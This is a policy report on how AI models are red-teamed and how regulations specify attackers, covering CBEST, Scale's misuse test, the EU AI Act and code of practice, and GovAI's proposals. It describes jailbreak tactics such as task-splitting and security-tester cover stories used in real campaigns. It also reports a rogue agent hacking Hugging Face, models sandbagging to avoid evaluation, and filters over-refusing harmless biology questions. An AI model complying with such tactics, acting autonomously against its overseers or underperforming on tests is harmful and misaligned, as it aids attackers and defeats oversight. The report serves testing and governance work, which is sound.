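Financial regulators use a different approach that needs far less data. The Bank of England introduced a testing scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar one, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both are threat-led, meaning the testers imitate groups likely to attack the particular bank.

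To begin a test, the bank chooses the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as payments. An intelligence company then studies which criminal or state-backed groups might attack those services and how the groups usually work. A red team turns this research into scenarios and carries them out on the bank's live systems over several weeks, while only a few employees know about the test. If the red team gets stuck, the bank can give it a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's account, so that the later stages still get tested. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together and the bank plans its repairs.

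This is close to a pure threat-model-specific evaluation, and it covers staff, procedures and monitoring as well as software. The leg-up makes the result harder to treat as a prediction, since a real group might have given up at that point. The result is still useful, because another group might have got further by luck or bribery.

The Bank of England publishes summaries of the test findings without naming the banks. The same ordinary problems recur, including weak passwords, missing updates, employees with more access than they need, poor monitoring, and staff, including those on helpdesks, whom the testers could deceive. Real intruders use the same weaknesses. The chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer told Parliament that the attackers who disrupted the company in 2025 got in by impersonating someone.

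That match is weak evidence that the scenarios predict breaches, because most large organisations have some of these problems and almost any competent test would find them. A proper check would compare the number of later breaches at banks that did well in the tests with the number at banks that did badly. Only the regulators have the results needed for this, and they keep individual banks' results confidential because publishing them would help attackers.

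### Scale's test of hacking requests

Most tests of whether an AI model will help a hacker are much simpler than a CBEST exercise. In September 2026 the AI company Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, November 2026) reports the results. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. An AI judge recorded a violation if the answer was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

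The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 810 harmful answers). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16% (fewer than 300), and the two best stayed under 1% (no more than 18 each).

The gap is too large to be explained by judge error, and it matters to an attacker who can choose between models. The 44% figure probably understates the danger from the open model, since its users can also retrain it to stop refusing. But UK AISI has found that open-weight models are consistently less capable at cyber tasks than the best closed ones, so a violation by an open model may be less useful to an attacker.

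Scale's guidance for a full red-team exercise is more demanding than this test. Graders rate how harmful the request is before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much the answer helped by what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, but one who receives working code only has to choose a target. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, because most people who ask for security help are developers, students or defenders.

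Attackers often use models as coding agents, so Oathout and colleagues also advise letting the model write and execute programs during a test and having experts judge the results. Scale has an interest in recommending this kind of testing because it sells it, but known cases of misuse support the advice.

### How hackers have used AI models

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including financial firms and government agencies. Oathout and colleagues repeat Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people intervened at only a handful of decision points. Anthropic said that a small number of the attacks succeeded, and that the model sometimes reported login details that didn't work, which hindered the attackers.

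The attackers got this help by dividing the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and by telling the model that it was working for a security company on a defensive test. They chose a closed model with safeguards although open models were available, which suggests that ability mattered more to them than a low refusal rate.

Two cases from early 2026 involved less organised attackers. Amazon reported in February that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords, and tended to move on when a target was well defended. The same month, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies after telling it the work was part of a bug bounty, a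 programme that pays people to report flaws.

Later evidence is less specific. Google's researchers said in September that hackers may be using AI to compare software before and after an update, identify the flaw it fixed, and attack anyone who has not installed it. VulnCheck recorded intruders exploiting flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and collecting login details, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. These logins would let a hacker use a closed model in someone else's name.

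| What the attackers did | Would single prompts cover it? | Would a scenario exercise cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be security testers | Yes | Yes |
| Split the job into harmless-looking tasks | No | Yes, if graders judge the whole conversation |
| Let an agent work through many steps with tools | No | Yes |
| Used stolen accounts | No | Only if it includes account checks |
| Tried weak passwords on many targets | Partly, as a request for a tool | Yes, in a test of the victim's systems |

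Scale's single prompts would have covered the cover stories but could not have covered the divided tasks, because a judge who sees only one harmless request and its harmless answer has no violation to mark. A model could have a violation rate under 1% on the 1,849 prompts and still have helped with most of the 2025 campaign.

A scenario exercise would have come closer, but only if its designers had thought to have the model do most of the work, which was a less obvious choice before 2025. According to UK AISI figures cited by Oathout and colleagues, AI models could complete 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later, so a scenario based on what earlier hackers had done with AI would have been out of date.

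The known cases also over-represent closed models. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign by monitoring its own users, which nobody can do for a model running on a hacker's own computer. The cases therefore can't show whether the open model's 44% has led to more attacks.

### Lessons from 100 AI products

Microsoft's red team has tested a wider range of systems than most. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) recommends starting with what a system can do and where people will use it, then working back to the attacks that could cause harm there. The team also found that testers seldom need to compute gradients because simpler methods usually work, as they do for criminals evading phishing filters.

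In one of their examples, an AI application that processed videos used an outdated video component with a familiar kind of software flaw, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a file. Testing the model with prompts would not have found this flaw. In another exercise, the team combined a jailbroken language model with speech software to see whether the system could run a telephone scam automatically, which tested a complete crime instead of a single harmful answer.

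Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming, which looks for new harms in a particular product, from benchmarking, which compares models on harms already defined. Their team uses automated tools to try more attacks, but relies on people to decide what to look for and how serious a result is. The paper gives examples and advice, not failure rates, so it can't show how many later incidents the team anticipated in its scenarios.

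They don't expect any product to become completely secure. They aim to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, which has long been security engineers' goal for ordinary software.

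## What laws and standards ask testers to do

Financial regulators oversee threat-led tests in which an intelligence company works out who would attack the bank being tested. Most newer AI rules leave that task to the developer. They require AI systems to resist attack, and some list the kinds of attack to consider, but they rarely specify how much time, money or skill the attacker should have.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

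The EU AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15, in the text published by the European Commission, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It treats accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example by having backups. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior. Where appropriate, developers must address tampering with training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

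Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists types of attack but doesn't describe who might carry them out. The developer of a program that reads medical scans could report its accuracy under small pixel changes, or could argue that nobody outside the hospital can alter a scan, and either might count as appropriate. Developers must declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no metric for robustness and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and relates their legal terms to machine learning research, partly to help the people writing the standards and benchmarks.

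No developer has to comply yet, because an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as toys and medical devices. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how to comply. But another law firm, Paul, Weiss, points out that the new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are late. If they are, each developer will have to work out what "appropriate" means.

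### NIST's classification of attacks

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance that classifies attacks on machine learning. It provides a vocabulary for threat models but does not require any particular test. NIST sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that make predictions, such as image classifiers, the main classes are evasion, poisoning of the training data or model, and privacy attacks. For generative models, NIST adds jailbreaks and prompt injection, and counts misuse of the model as a separate attacker goal.

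A tester could use these categories to describe the rooftop experiments on traffic signs as evasion by an attacker who controls a physical object and can't see inside the model. Two teams that used the categories could tell whether they had tested the same kind of attacker. They might still disagree about how strong the attacker was, because NIST doesn't specify how much time or money the attacker has.

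### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers one way to comply with these rules. The code includes a *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its lead drafters assumed would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

The chapter requires each company to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company writes "appropriate" scenarios of how the harm might happen, and decides how many to write and in how much detail. Its tests must get at least as much out of the model as the people misusing it in those scenarios could. The tests must also use state-of-the-art methods, so a company can't justify a weak test by writing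 an undemanding scenario.

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or retraining. Testers must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The chapter gives no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of hours or dollars. Each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

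The chapter is far more precise about outsiders who try to steal a model. Companies must protect against a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. If "several months" means three and each person works 150 hours a month, the group has 4,500 hours. UK AISI's experts, who had inside information, needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. Stealing a model is a different task, but if the code assumed the same attacker for jailbreaks, probably no current model would count as sufficiently robust.

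Companies that follow the code must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time they release a model. The report describes how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, the testers' access and resources, and the limits of the safeguards. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which would let officials spot some of the judging errors found in jailbreak benchmarks. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas UK AISI had only a few days with Fable 5's launch safeguards.

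In one place, the code does rely on a fixed general test. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model scores no higher than an already assessed model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and if the company has no other reason to expect greater risk. The company therefore benefits from a low score, the reverse of the usual incentive. If the model performed below its real ability, the company could get an exemption it didn't deserve. This is one reason the chapter requires testers to guard against models that hide what they can do.

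### A classified benchmark in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing requirement.

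The order's testing provisions don't specify an attacker or mention safeguards. A model could reach the threshold with excellent safeguards or none. Ten days after the order, the government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a safeguard bypass, which a benchmark of cyber ability would not have measured.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's public criteria for classifying risk. The government finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The same month, Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using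 AI framework* (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies amid criticism of how little they had revealed about the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, has proposed a way to make companies' results comparable for one kind of misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

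1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk, and report how often they block harmless requests.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards.
3. Assess each major way of offering the model separately, because the safeguards may differ.
4. Specify how the required safeguards become stronger as the model gives more help with biological work, even within one capability tier.
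5. Report how new findings lead to a reassessment of the safeguards.
6. Set up trusted-access programmes for vetted scientists as models become more useful to them.
7. Add other forms of oversight if those scientists get a model with looser restrictions.

Fable 5 shows why the first and third recommendations matter. Its early filters blocked harmless biology questions, and a test that counted only harmful answers would not have measured how many. A single score also could not have described both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

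The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness of capability tiers. If a company sets one requirement for a whole tier, a model that has barely entered it needs the same safeguards as one that has almost left it. A simple calculation, which is not GovAI's own, shows how the requirement could rise instead. Let g be the amount by which a model's unrestricted help raises a would-be attacker's chance of success, and q the share of such people who get past the safeguards. The average increase in the chance of success is then gq. To keep it below a limit k, the safeguards must satisfy

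$$q\le\frac{k}{g}$$

Suppose k is 0.2 percentage points. If the model raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 points, the safeguards can let through at most 10% of attackers. If a later model raises it by 20 points, that limit falls to 1%. This increase, g, is hard to measure because nobody can run a realistic trial of building a biological weapon.

GovAI also notes that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model itself and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes "safeguard levels" that would combine all of these and indicate which threat actors a deployment could withstand. These levels would come close to a threat-model-specific evaluation with a common scale, but GovAI has only outlined them so far.

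### Who chooses the attacker

| Text | General requirement | Attacker described | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | "Appropriate" robustness | None, only types of attack | How strong an attacker to test |
| EU code, on misuse | State-of-the-art tests under adversarial pressure | None by default | Scenarios, attackers and acceptable risk |
| EU code, on theft | Security measures listed in an appendix | Ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million | Which other attackers to add |
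| NIST's classification | None | Categories of goal, capability and knowledge | Which attacker and test to choose |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified benchmark of cyber ability | None | Whether to take part |
| GovAI's proposal | Shared benchmarks and standard reporting | Levels for different attackers, in outline | Which safeguards to use |

A fixed general test lets a regulator or customer compare two companies, which is why GovAI wants shared benchmarks. But developers can train for a test they have seen, as they can with jailbreak benchmarks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard partly avoids this problem by treating a failure as informative and a pass as weak evidence.

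A scenario test fits the risk better, since a company that offers a model only to vetted hospitals faces different attackers from one that publishes the weights. But it gives the developer a reason to assume a weak attacker. Suppose an expert needs seven hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and has the same chance of success in every hour. The developer could honestly report an attack success rate of about 13% if the scenario allows one hour, or more than 99% if it allows a 40-hour week.

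Developers already assume different attackers when they decide which abilities require safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. For biological weapons, OpenAI's lower threshold concerned "novices" with a basic relevant technical background, while Google DeepMind's concerned people with low to medium resources. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, considered someone with only introductory biology experience. The less skilled the person, the more help the model must give to cross the threshold, so a company that considers only beginners may add safeguards later than one that also considers experts.

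The baselines also differ. OpenAI compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks uses the tools available now. So on Anthropic's scale, a dangerous ability counts for less once a competitor has released it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also offers companies a template for following the EU code and tells them they can customise its example scenarios. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly has large developers write their own frameworks and thresholds, but requires them to publish the result, so outsiders can at least see which attacker a company chose. A bill published by US Representative Trahan's office would go further by having licensed outside bodies assess whether a company's framework is adequate.

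The code's definition of a thief suggests a compromise between the two kinds of test that would be better than either. A regulator could publish a few standard attackers, each with a budget and a level of access, and let independent testers choose the attacks. Companies could then compare results without knowing in advance which attacks to train against. The descriptions would need regular updates, because AI tools keep increasing what ten people can do in a few months. The people who led the code's drafting recommended reviewing it about every two years, which already looks slow.

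### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

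Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The people who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit. According to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. There appears to be no published decision yet on whether a company's scenarios were too easy or its safeguards "sufficiently robust".

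The closest thing to a public audit is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a non-governmental comparison of companies' published practices with the code. It credited Anthropic with mapping expected attackers, methods and harms, but found no public safety framework for at least three other developers. This kind of comparison can show whether a company has described an attacker, but it can't show whether the company's safeguards would stop one.

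In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first test of the new enforcement powers. Days before those powers took effect, a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A test designed around a person using a jailbreak would not cover an agent that goes wrong by itself, although the code's list of risks includes loss of control.

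The code's rules on incidents could eventually provide evidence about how well tests predict failures. A company that follows them must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. It must later explain the cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The AI Office could then compare the company's test results with its account of what went wrong after release. Outsiders may not be able to make the same comparison, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their test reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
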